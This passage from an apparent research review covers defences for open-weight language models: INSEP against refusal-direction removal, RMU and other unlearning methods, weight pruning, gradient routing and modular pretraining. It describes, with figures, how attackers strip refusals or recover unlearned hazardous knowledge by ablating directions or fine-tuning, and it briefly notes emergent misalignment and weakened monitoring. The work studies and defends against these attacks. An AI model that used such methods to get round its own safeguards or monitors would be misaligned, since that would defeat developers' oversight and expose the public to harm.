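INSEP had the highest average composite on all eight models. It was weakest on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where it scored 0.629 and ART scored 0.614. Circuit breaking beat INSEP on that model when Brugere and colleagues counted only the strongest attack.

Ranking the defences by harm alone would have been misleading. Aliases had the second-lowest average harm but the lowest composite, because they often broke the model. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, aliases had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of the answers addressed the question. Latent adversarial training reached a harm score of 0.003 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by making it refuse about 87% of harmless requests. That model also kept only 66% of its general knowledge score, so its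 composite was 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66, or about 0.087. On six of the eight models, some defence had lower harm than INSEP, but each time that defence had damaged the model.

The results for latent adversarial training also support the doubts raised by Abbas and colleagues' experiment. When the difference-in-means direction was simply removed, models trained this way had an average harm of 0.436, hardly better than the 0.455 for undefended models. Muhamed and colleagues found much stronger protection on Llama 3, where the same kind of attack succeeded only 6.8% of the time, but their model answered only 20.8% of safe questions that resembled harmful ones.

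INSEP had an advantage in this comparison because its training includes protection against agreeable openings. Leaving that attack out barely changes the result, as INSEP scores 0.789 and ART, the next best, scores 0.540. Poor settings for the other defences don't explain the gap either, at least on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Brugere and colleagues tried about 100 configurations of each of four rival defences on that model, and the best reached 0.763, compared with 0.864 for INSEP with its default settings.

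It is less clear how much of INSEP's success comes from the overlap. Brugere and colleagues retrained the Qwen model without individual parts of the method:

| Version | Composite |
|---|---|
| Full INSEP | 0.878 |
| Random choice of requests and layer | 0.856 |
| No penalty for changing refusals | 0.798 |
| No training against agreeable openings | 0.774 |
| No separability term | 0.705 |
| No penalty for changing harmless answers | 0.486 |
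| Undefended model | 0.471 |

Without the separability term, the model kept over half of its improvement over the undefended model, so much of the improvement comes from the training to preserve refusals and ordinary answers. The separability term still adds a lot. Choosing the most separable requests seems to matter little, since the gain over choosing at random is small and could be due to chance. Without the penalty for changing harmless answers, the model was less harmful under most of the attacks but often incoherent, so this version would have looked better on a test that measured only harm.

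### Attacks that INSEP may not withstand

Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison. In a short test on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning raised harm to 0.717 with INSEP, compared with 0.727 without any defence. None of the other defences did much better. INSEP therefore raises A, the difficulty of restoring harmful behaviour, only to that of a short fine-tuning run. This still excludes attackers who have no harmful examples or cannot train a model, who could otherwise restore harmful behaviour by removing a direction.

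Brugere and colleagues also did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. INSEP trains against the difference between averages, so its results give little evidence of how well it would resist such a search. They also left out the attack that recomputes the direction after each removal, which worked so well against decoys. Decoys appeared too late for them to include in the comparison.

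The token position where the attacker reads the activations also matters. INSEP normally reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. When attackers could choose among the last five tokens, the worst-case harm for the small Llama model rose to 0.328, still well below 0.795 for the undefended version. Training INSEP at all five positions lowered it to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

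Computing the direction from requests outside INSEP's training data did not help the attacker much. In the main tests, the attackers' requests largely overlapped with that data, which could have made the defence look better than it is. But when Brugere and colleagues used a separate collection of requests on the small Llama model, removing the direction produced a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

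### What overlap costs the defender

Developers also use the separation between harmful and harmless requests to detect harm and steer the model. If INSEP removed that separation entirely, it would protect refusal but weaken monitoring.

Brugere and colleagues measured part of this loss at one layer of the small Llama model. Before INSEP, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one along the difference-in-means direction 99.7% of the time. Afterwards it did so 48.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. A detector that uses that direction would therefore stop working. However, a linear classifier trained on the defended model's activations still ranked the requests correctly 99.9% of the time.

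Both results are possible because a classifier can account for how much activations vary in each direction. A gap of 0.1 between the averages is too small to be useful along a direction where activations typically vary by 1, but it is obvious along one where they vary by 0.01. The classifier can rely on the second direction, while the difference in averages gives that direction no extra weight.

This remaining separation seems to help the defender more than the attacker. When Brugere and colleagues removed the classifier's direction from the model, the harm score was only 0.036, compared with 0.395 when they did the same to the undefended version. The direction distinguishes the requests but apparently does not control whether the model refuses them. This is promising because a developer could keep a working detector without giving the attacker a direction worth removing.

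The detector may not work as well in practice. The same direction already separated the requests at the first layer of the original model, before the model had processed them much, so the classifier may be recognising their subject or vocabulary. The test requests also came from the same collection as INSEP's training data. Shah and colleagues' probes lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and this classifier could too. Brugere and colleagues did not test it on disguised requests, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

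The classifier also has less room for error after INSEP. The distance between the two averages, adjusted for how much the activations vary, fell from 18.6 to 4.7 over the usual 150 training steps, and to 2.7 when training continued for 900 steps. The ranking stayed above 99% at both points. But a monitor has to apply a chosen cut-off to new requests, so a smaller gap could cause more missed requests or false alarms even when the ranking is almost perfect.

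Brugere and colleagues did not test whether a developer can still steer the defended model, but their measurements suggest that steering with a difference-in-means vector would be harder. The average cosine similarity between vectors computed from separate sets of requests fell from 0.99 before INSEP to about 0.8 afterwards, and in the middle layers the vectors became less than a tenth as long. A developer could save a steering vector from before the training, but if adding that vector still made the model refuse, an attacker who found a similar one might be able to subtract it.

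A developer might also avoid this drawback by monitoring harmfulness instead of refusal. The harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found was clearest at the end of the user's request, before the formatting tokens. INSEP works at the last of those tokens, so a harmfulness detector that reads the earlier position might be less affected. Decoys could even make detection easier, because they add a large signal that appears mainly on harmful requests. The published tests of these defences don't cover either possibility.

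Robust refusal may not require harmful and harmless requests to overlap inside the model. Kuo and colleagues compared two defences against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM, by removing the refusal direction and plotting the activations after the models had begun to answer. TAR resisted the attack best and also showed the clearest separation between harmful and harmless requests. They suggest that a model needs to tell the two apart to refuse reliably. The plot is weak evidence for this, since a model writing a refusal will have different activations from one writing an answer. TAR had also lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, so some of its resistance may have come from damage to the model.

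## Why does unlearned knowledge come back?

A developer who cannot stop attackers from removing a model's refusals could try to remove its harmful knowledge instead, so that its answers are of no use to attackers even when it complies. Deleting the dangerous text from the training data and repeating pretraining would do this, but it is very expensive. Unlearning methods instead fine-tune the finished model on a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains knowledge the model should keep.

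Researchers usually test unlearning with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Picking the right option is much easier than giving someone usable help, so the scores are only a rough guide to danger.

### How RMU suppresses knowledge

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in 2024, together with WMDP. RMU chooses a layer and a random unit vector u, then trains some of the model's early layers to minimise

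L = average of ‖h − cu‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, c sets the length of the random target cu, and α sets how strongly RMU protects other knowledge. The forget term pushes activations on dangerous text towards cu, while the retain term keeps activations on other text close to their original values. The later layers cannot extract usable information from cu, so the model answers dangerous questions with gibberish.

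If every dangerous text produced exactly cu, the later layers could not tell one dangerous question from another. But training can lower the loss almost as far by adding a large vector to whatever is already there, which preserves the differences between questions. Suppose h₀ = (3, 4) and cu = (100, 0). The squared distance between them is 97² + 4² = 9,425. Adding cu to h₀ gives (103, 4), whose squared distance from cu is 3² + 4² = 25. The loss has fallen by 99.7%, but the second coordinate is still 4.

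The 4 is hard to use, though, because each layer rescales an activation to a standard size before using it. If we scale the activation to length 1, its second number is 0.8 before unlearning and 0.04 afterwards. Directional ablation along u turns (103, 4) into (0, 4), so the second number is large again after rescaling. This removes the first number, but a real activation has thousands of others.

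In *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) found this pattern in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The length of its activations on dangerous prompts jumped at the layer RMU had targeted. They estimated the added vector by subtracting the original model's average activation from the unlearned model's. Removing this vector made the model coherent again and recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and 45% on cybersecurity. They took the remaining loss as a sign of deeper unlearning. RMU may have diverted neurons the model needed for these subjects, although their early checks of this were inconclusive.

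Variants of RMU mostly change the target. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham et al., 2024) found that RMU works poorly in later layers, where activations can be longer than the fixed target. Its Adaptive RMU makes the target's length proportional to the original activation's. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang et al., 2025) also tested a variant whose target is h₀ plus a random vector, which makes the addition explicit.

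The 2025 study compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Words from the forget set act as the trigger, and even one of them in a harmless question can disrupt the answer. Unlearning can therefore make a model less useful to ordinary users while leaving the knowledge in place. Adding a little random noise to the activations on retain text during training made the models less sensitive to these words.

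### Three tests of durability

Researchers mainly test whether unlearning lasts by editing a model's activations, training it on the forgotten material, or training it on unrelated material. Editing activations adds no facts to the model, so any knowledge that returns must have been there already. Training on the forgotten material may teach it again, so recovery means little unless it is faster than in a model that never had the knowledge. Training on unrelated material can't teach the missing answers, so recovery again shows that they survived. This kind of recovery could also happen by accident when someone fine-tunes an unlearned model for a harmless purpose.

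*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses all three on Zephyr and compares RMU with two methods based on preference training. The paper uses DPO to make the model prefer refusals to correct answers about dangerous biology. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the unwanted answers and makes them less likely. The table gives accuracy on 1,273 biology questions from WMDP.

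| Stage or test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After unlearning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Direction removed at every layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Trained on 5 forgotten examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Trained on 10 harmless biology examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Łucki and colleagues completely undid RMU by removing a separate direction at each layer. Arditi and Chughtai had removed one direction throughout the model and reached only 54.2%. Much of what had looked like deeper unlearning of biology was therefore reversible too. Removing directions only at the few layers that RMU had trained was enough to recover all the unlearned knowledge.

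The methods based on preference training resisted the attack better, but removing directions still recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to NPO and 62% of that lost to DPO. It also damaged the models, lowering the NPO model's general knowledge score from 52.1% to 45.6%. Removing a direction at just one layer raised biology accuracy to 38% at most, so these methods seem to spread suppression across many layers. A cruder version of the attack, which removed only the main direction of variation in the activations, recovered little of the accuracy lost to either method.

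NPO resisted best in all three tests, but it had lowered the model's general knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1% before any attack, so some of its resistance may come from damage to the model. Training on 1,000 harmless examples restored the biology knowledge in all three models.

RMU was the easiest method to reverse, but it was also the best at hiding knowledge from anyone reading the activations. When Łucki and colleagues decoded answers directly from each layer, accuracy at the best layer was 31.8% for RMU and 48.2% for DPO.

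The strongest attack on RMU used the original model to find the directions. Without the original model, accuracy rose only to between 52.5% and 54.6%. This matters when a developer publishes only the unlearned version, because attackers then don't have the original.

Refusal does not explain most of the suppression. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested models made with six unlearning methods and found a clean refusal direction in only one of them. But other kinds of suppression can be concentrated in a single direction too. According to *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, the LUNAR method changes a model's weights almost entirely along one direction, and removing that direction restored all the forgotten answers tested.

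Even when a concept has a clean representation, suppressing it may not remove the model's knowledge of it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that suppressing a single sparse autoencoder feature specific to French stopped Gemma 3 from writing French but left its understanding of French intact.

### Hidden or erased?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead and that the training text reflected this. Unlearning has removed the date only if the final weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

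I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger built a practical substitute, which is a stricter version of training on forgotten material. They divided the facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing some facts would not help anyone guess the others. After the model had unlearned both groups, they trained it on one and tested it on the other. If the untrained facts came back, the training must have lifted a general suppression, since it could not have taught them.

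They mainly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. The facts covered dates of events, general academic subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting forget text and better at predicting retain text. Their main measure was

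recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on facts learned in pretraining, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. This rate overstates recovery a little because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 64%, a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 56%, or about 80% of the original accuracy above guessing. Most of the information was still in the model by either measure.

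Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the unlearned dates.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Their recovery rates were below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. Facts learned through fine-tuning may be less deeply embedded and easier to remove. Evaluations that teach a model invented facts and then remove them could therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for real dangerous knowledge.

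The test can show that information survived, but it can't prove that information is gone, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that recovering some would not bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by training a model to hide some birthdays while keeping others, but retraining still raised accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

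Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, which makes their findings of shallow unlearning less trustworthy. This objection applies most to training on the forgotten facts themselves. It applies much less to Deeb and Roger's training on independent facts, and hardly at all to the removal of directions, which involved no training and still recovered everything RMU had hidden.

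### Unlearning along weaker directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, suggest why relearning is so easy. They recorded a Llama model's activations on text it was meant to forget and found their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning often reversed over 90% of that change, but it reversed much less of the change along minor components.

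Two theorems connect these observations. If σ(k)² is the variance of the activations along component k, then

average squared change from unlearning ∝ σ(k)²

share reversed by relearning ≈ 1 − exp(−a σ(k)² t)

where t is the number of relearning steps and a is a constant. In words, training acts most strongly where activations vary most. That is where unlearning makes most of its changes, and also where relearning undoes them fastest. Suppose a × t = 3. Relearning then reverses 95% of the change along a component with variance 1, but only 3% along one with variance 0.01, which would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%.

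Even those extra steps might not be enough. Dominant components reflect features that many texts share, so training on some forgotten texts also restores these features for others. Minor components mostly reflect details of individual texts, and the corrections for different texts tend to cancel out.

The experiments are more important than the theorems because the theorems assume that activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights and that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant components as the forget text. The theorems also treat relearning as a return to the original activations, but an attacker needs only the right answers and might get them without restoring those activations.

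Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so lowering the loss mostly requires changing the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP breaking, which pushes MLP layer outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. They also combined it with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier method that filters shared patterns out of each weight update. As in Deeb and Roger's test, they retrained each model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the rest.

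| Method | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after relearning | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% (no unlearning) | n/a | 64.0% (no unlearning) | n/a |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
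| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MCU made little difference on its own, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Together they kept accuracy on the unlearned topics close to guessing, even after relearning. General-knowledge accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original 65.1%, whereas RMU alone had lowered it to 52.8% when unlearning cybersecurity and 45.5% when unlearning biology. MCU was not always the best addition to CIR. Replacing it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights have less effect, gave an accuracy after relearning of 28.5% on cybersecurity but 31.4% on biology.

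A control experiment gives the best support for the theory. Xiao and colleagues found that removing the dominant directions from the loss limited relearning, but removing the same number of middle-ranked or random directions did not. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 36.9% with middle-ranked directions removed and 37.6% with random ones removed, about the same as the 37.2% with none removed.

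However, the test sets were small. Each was a held-out fifth of the questions, about 41 for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, so MCU's 3.3-point advantage over CIR on biology amounts to about one question. The cybersecurity result is more reliable because the difference is larger and also appeared in two other models. MCU lowered accuracy after relearning from 30.3% to 24.3% in a Gemma model and from 41.7% to 36.4% in a Qwen model.

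MCU also resisted an attacker who trained the model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. Xiao and colleagues did not test adversarial prompts or the removal of directions, the attack that defeated RMU.

These results concern dominant directions, which are not always clean ones. Activations could vary very little along a concept's clean direction. But developers who want to detect or steer a concept will usually look for a direction that is both clean and strong. If Xiao and colleagues are right, such a direction is a poor choice for unlearning, because high variance makes changes along it both easy to make and easy to reverse. A developer might do better to monitor a concept along its dominant direction and unlearn the knowledge along weaker ones.

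### Training a fresh model

Another option is to abandon the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether unlearning would last if a model was trained to behave as though it had never learned the unwanted skill. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. The same happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills and addition and subtraction were the wanted ones.

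An unlearning method that changes only a model's outputs can therefore leave the ability in the weights, much as DPO left GPT-2's toxic vectors almost unchanged. But when the researchers trained a new model with random weights to match the oracle's outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The new model had started with no knowledge of Korean and could learn little of it from the oracle's outputs.

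A developer of a real model has no oracle, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher and trained a new model to copy its outputs, which is called distillation. They tried this after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget text as uncertain as possible. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, and sometimes relearning was nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data.

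The student can be only as good as its teacher. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic, where its teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right. The uncertainty method produced a better teacher, which scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division.

Distilling into a completely new model costs a lot of computing, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights, then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

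θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1 with full-sized noise, the student starts from scratch. More damage leaves less to recover but takes longer to repair.

At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining would have needed, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. This raises A, the difficulty of restoring the knowledge, about as far as filtering would, but it also raises D, from a short fine-tuning run to more than half the computing needed to retrain the model. The detailed evidence comes from very small models and broad skills such as a language, although UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP. The extra computing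 may be easier to accept for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run. They would only have to add the unlearning step before distillation, as long as they kept the original model private.

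## Can harmful abilities be gathered in a few weights and deleted?

An attacker with the weights can reuse any direction that remains in the model, but not a part that the developer deleted before release. Clean representation could therefore favour the defender outright if a harmful ability depends on a few weights that do little else. It is hard to find such weights, or to train the model so that they exist.

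### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues looked for these weights in three finished chat models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. They bypassed each model's refusals, collected its answers to harmful requests, and gave every weight a score:

score = weight × (rate at which the loss on the harmful answers changes with that weight)

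Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus its score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a rate of −0.2 scores −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answers less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers. The researchers kept weights with positive scores because those weights make such answers less likely. They also scored the weights on ordinary instructions and kept any that were important for those.

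That left between 5 and 10 weights in every million. Setting them to zero reduced harmful answers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. All three models' scores fell by more than 99% on translated requests combined with a role-playing instruction. On long prompts filled with examples of an assistant complying, the Qwen models' scores fell by more than 90%, but the Llama model's fell only from 0.43 to 0.24.

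One of the hardest tests disabled refusal and made the model begin its answer by agreeing. Deleting the weights lowered the Llama model's score from 0.67 to 0.35. After deletion, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger Qwen model scored 0.46. Many of the remaining answers were incoherent, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one usable answer.

The choice of weights mattered. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect, and deleting the next-ranked weights had less effect than deleting the top-ranked ones. Deleting weights found using one kind of harm also reduced others. For example, deleting weights identified from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had removed examples that combined the two kinds of harm being tested. A developer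 may therefore not need examples of every kind of harm.

The same method could not isolate factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues tried to delete the weights behind answers to trivia questions, the models also got worse at writing harmful answers, roughly in proportion. The method therefore seems to work on harmful behaviour, but harmful knowledge could be as hard to remove as trivia.

Deletion also made the models more cautious about harmless requests. The Llama model refused 2.3% of ordinary personal finance questions before deletion and 70.1% after. The Qwen models usually still answered, but often apologised first.

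A small number of weights can still be spread across many layers. The researchers could disable refusal by deleting weights in five to seven consecutive layers. To get the full reduction in harmful answers, they had to delete weights in half the layers of the Llama model, and no half of the layers was enough in either Qwen model. An attacker removing refusal therefore has fewer layers to target than a developer removing harmful answers.

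### The effect of alignment training

Orgad and colleagues also tested checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model from different stages of training. At each stage, they measured how far they could reduce harmful answers without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The table shows the reduction when refusal was disabled and the answer began by agreeing.

| Latest training stage | Reduction in harmful answers |
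|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.6% |

When the model could still refuse, the reduction after the first of these stages was 82.4%. Deleting weights at that point mostly made the model refuse more, so much of the benefit disappeared when it could not refuse. After preference training, deletion also impaired the model's ability to write harmful answers. An instruction-tuned Mistral model with no explicit safety training showed only a 39.7% reduction under the same conditions, which suggests that learning to follow instructions is not enough to separate these weights.

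Each stage used different data, so the comparison does not show that DPO itself was responsible. The researchers also measured the percentages on the same collection of requests they used to find the weights, so the reductions could be smaller on new requests.

These later stages may also help attackers, since Labunets found that refusals became easier to remove after them. The same period of training may therefore make it easier to remove both the weights that produce harmful answers and the safeguard against those answers.

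### What further training restores

Only 30 harmful examples were enough to restore most of the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers, but the recovered answers were often less useful than they looked. A separate model rated from 1 to 10 how much each answer would help someone with bad intentions. Answers from the unpruned models had a median rating of 9, while many from the pruned models scored between 1 and 4. When asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, an unpruned model gave a detailed specification, while the pruned model gave a name and a one-sentence description. The automatic harmfulness score was 0.95 for the first answer and 0.81 for the second, so that measure can overstate how much an attacker has recovered.

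Thirty examples is also a very small attack, and a longer one would probably recover more of the harmful behaviour. Deleting these weights therefore raises A, the difficulty of restoring the behaviour, from almost nothing to at least a short fine-tuning run. It also gives some protection when people fine-tune a model on ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken refusal by accident. After such fine-tuning, the pruned models' harmfulness scores were 32% to 88% lower than the full models'.

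Emergent misalignment also seems to depend on a small set of weights. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports or risky financial advice. They used the resulting models' answers to score how important each weight was, deleted the most important ones from the original models, and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned models learned to give the bad advice just as well, but they became broadly misaligned much less often. Deleting weights found with one subject often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

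Deleting the weights behind ordinary harmful answers did not reliably prevent emergent misalignment, so the two problems probably have different mechanisms. The protection also had side effects in some cases, including a significant drop in one Qwen model's coding scores. It would suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, which can delete the weights before training starts. It would do little to stop someone who wants the narrow bad behaviour itself, because the pruned models still learned it.

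### Choosing where a model stores knowledge

A developer can decide before training where in a model certain knowledge should go, instead of searching the finished model for the weights that hold it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way to do this. For each piece of training text, an algorithm calculates how every weight should change so that the model predicts the text better. Ordinary training applies all these changes, while gradient routing blocks some of them depending on the text, so that chosen text mainly affects chosen parts of the network.

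In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and, whenever it was learning to predict the word "California", let the learning signal pass through only one number in the residual stream across the middle layers. That number also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other related words, though the researchers hadn't restricted the learning signal for those. Adding a constant to the number made the model write about California. A concept stored this neatly is very easy to steer, so defenders gain an advantage only when the developer deletes the part of the model that stores it.

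Cloud and colleagues then tried deletion in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, routed stories about forests and trees to them, and removed them after training. When every such story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the most lasting protection against retraining. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU after adjusting for general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than both filtering and RMU, although it made the model worse at other stories.

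They suggest that absorption explains the method's advantage when labels are missing. Labelled text first builds useful features in the chosen part of the network. Those features help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers routed only 20 common words related to virology. They deleted the chosen part, repaired the model with a little ordinary training, and retrained it on two biology documents. The model's loss on similar documents was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 words from the measurement reduced the 0.18 increase only to 0.17, so the deleted part had held more than those words. However, retraining on two documents is a mild test of relearning.

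### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of this idea called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the dangerous subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Training followed three rules:

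- Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- While the model trained on a sample of text labelled as other subjects, the reserved weights were zero, so the model learned to manage without them.
- The remaining text trained the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. Their method blocked changes to the other weights but let the learning signal pass through the network normally. Cloud and colleagues' version also interrupted that signal, which disrupted training more. It still allowed some biology text to change weights outside the reserved part.

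The third rule makes the method tolerant of labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it in full. With selective masking, much of what the model learns from a missed document should still go into the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted ability. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was about 0.7% (965,000 ÷ 144,000,000), compared with 100% by definition for filtering.

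Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The researchers also tested for absorption directly and found that unlabeled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, in relative terms, than English text did. This is good evidence for absorption, although Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone from the Wikipedia model, they fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. They did the same with a model treated with RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

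| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |

Recovery took seven times as much biology text with selective masking as with RMU. The attacker had to supply about two-thirds as much biology text as the entire training set contained (about 137 million tokens), which is close to teaching the subject again. However, selective masking had also made the model slightly worse in general, which could slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that had the same level of general knowledge, masking's advantage over the weak filter disappeared by the later stages of fine-tuning.

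The model did only modestly worse on subjects such as history and culture, where it matched an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it matched one trained with 38% less compute, compared with 7% less for the weak filter and 67% less for the strict one. The models were too small to answer questions about dangerous biology, so all these results measure how well they predict text.

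### Several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP layer for every restricted subject. After a single training run, a developer can keep or remove any combination of modules. In an 800-million-parameter model, the restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which served as a harmless stand-in for specialised code.

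Knowledge of a subject was measured as the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss, so a model that has lost the subject should have a low ratio. With accurate labels, GRAM did nearly as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects. With only half the training data labelled, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A model with a ratio of 0.60 can still predict text on those subjects fairly well, though part of that ability comes from general skill with language.

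Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The difference between removed and retained subjects grew with size, which is encouraging for larger models. However, they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes and did not test whether the separation lasts through instruction tuning or preference training. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it is weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do.

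### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These pretraining methods are no use to a developer who has already trained a model without them. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to add the separation later, using models that have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, has four stages:

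1. REX finds the experts in each layer that dangerous text uses most compared with ordinary text. It adds copies of eight of them and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model so that dangerous text can change no experts except the new ones, while ordinary text can use and change only the original ones. The router learns to send dangerous text to the new experts.
3. It removes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the rest of the model.
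4. It reattaches the new experts while the developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary instructions, then removes them again before release.
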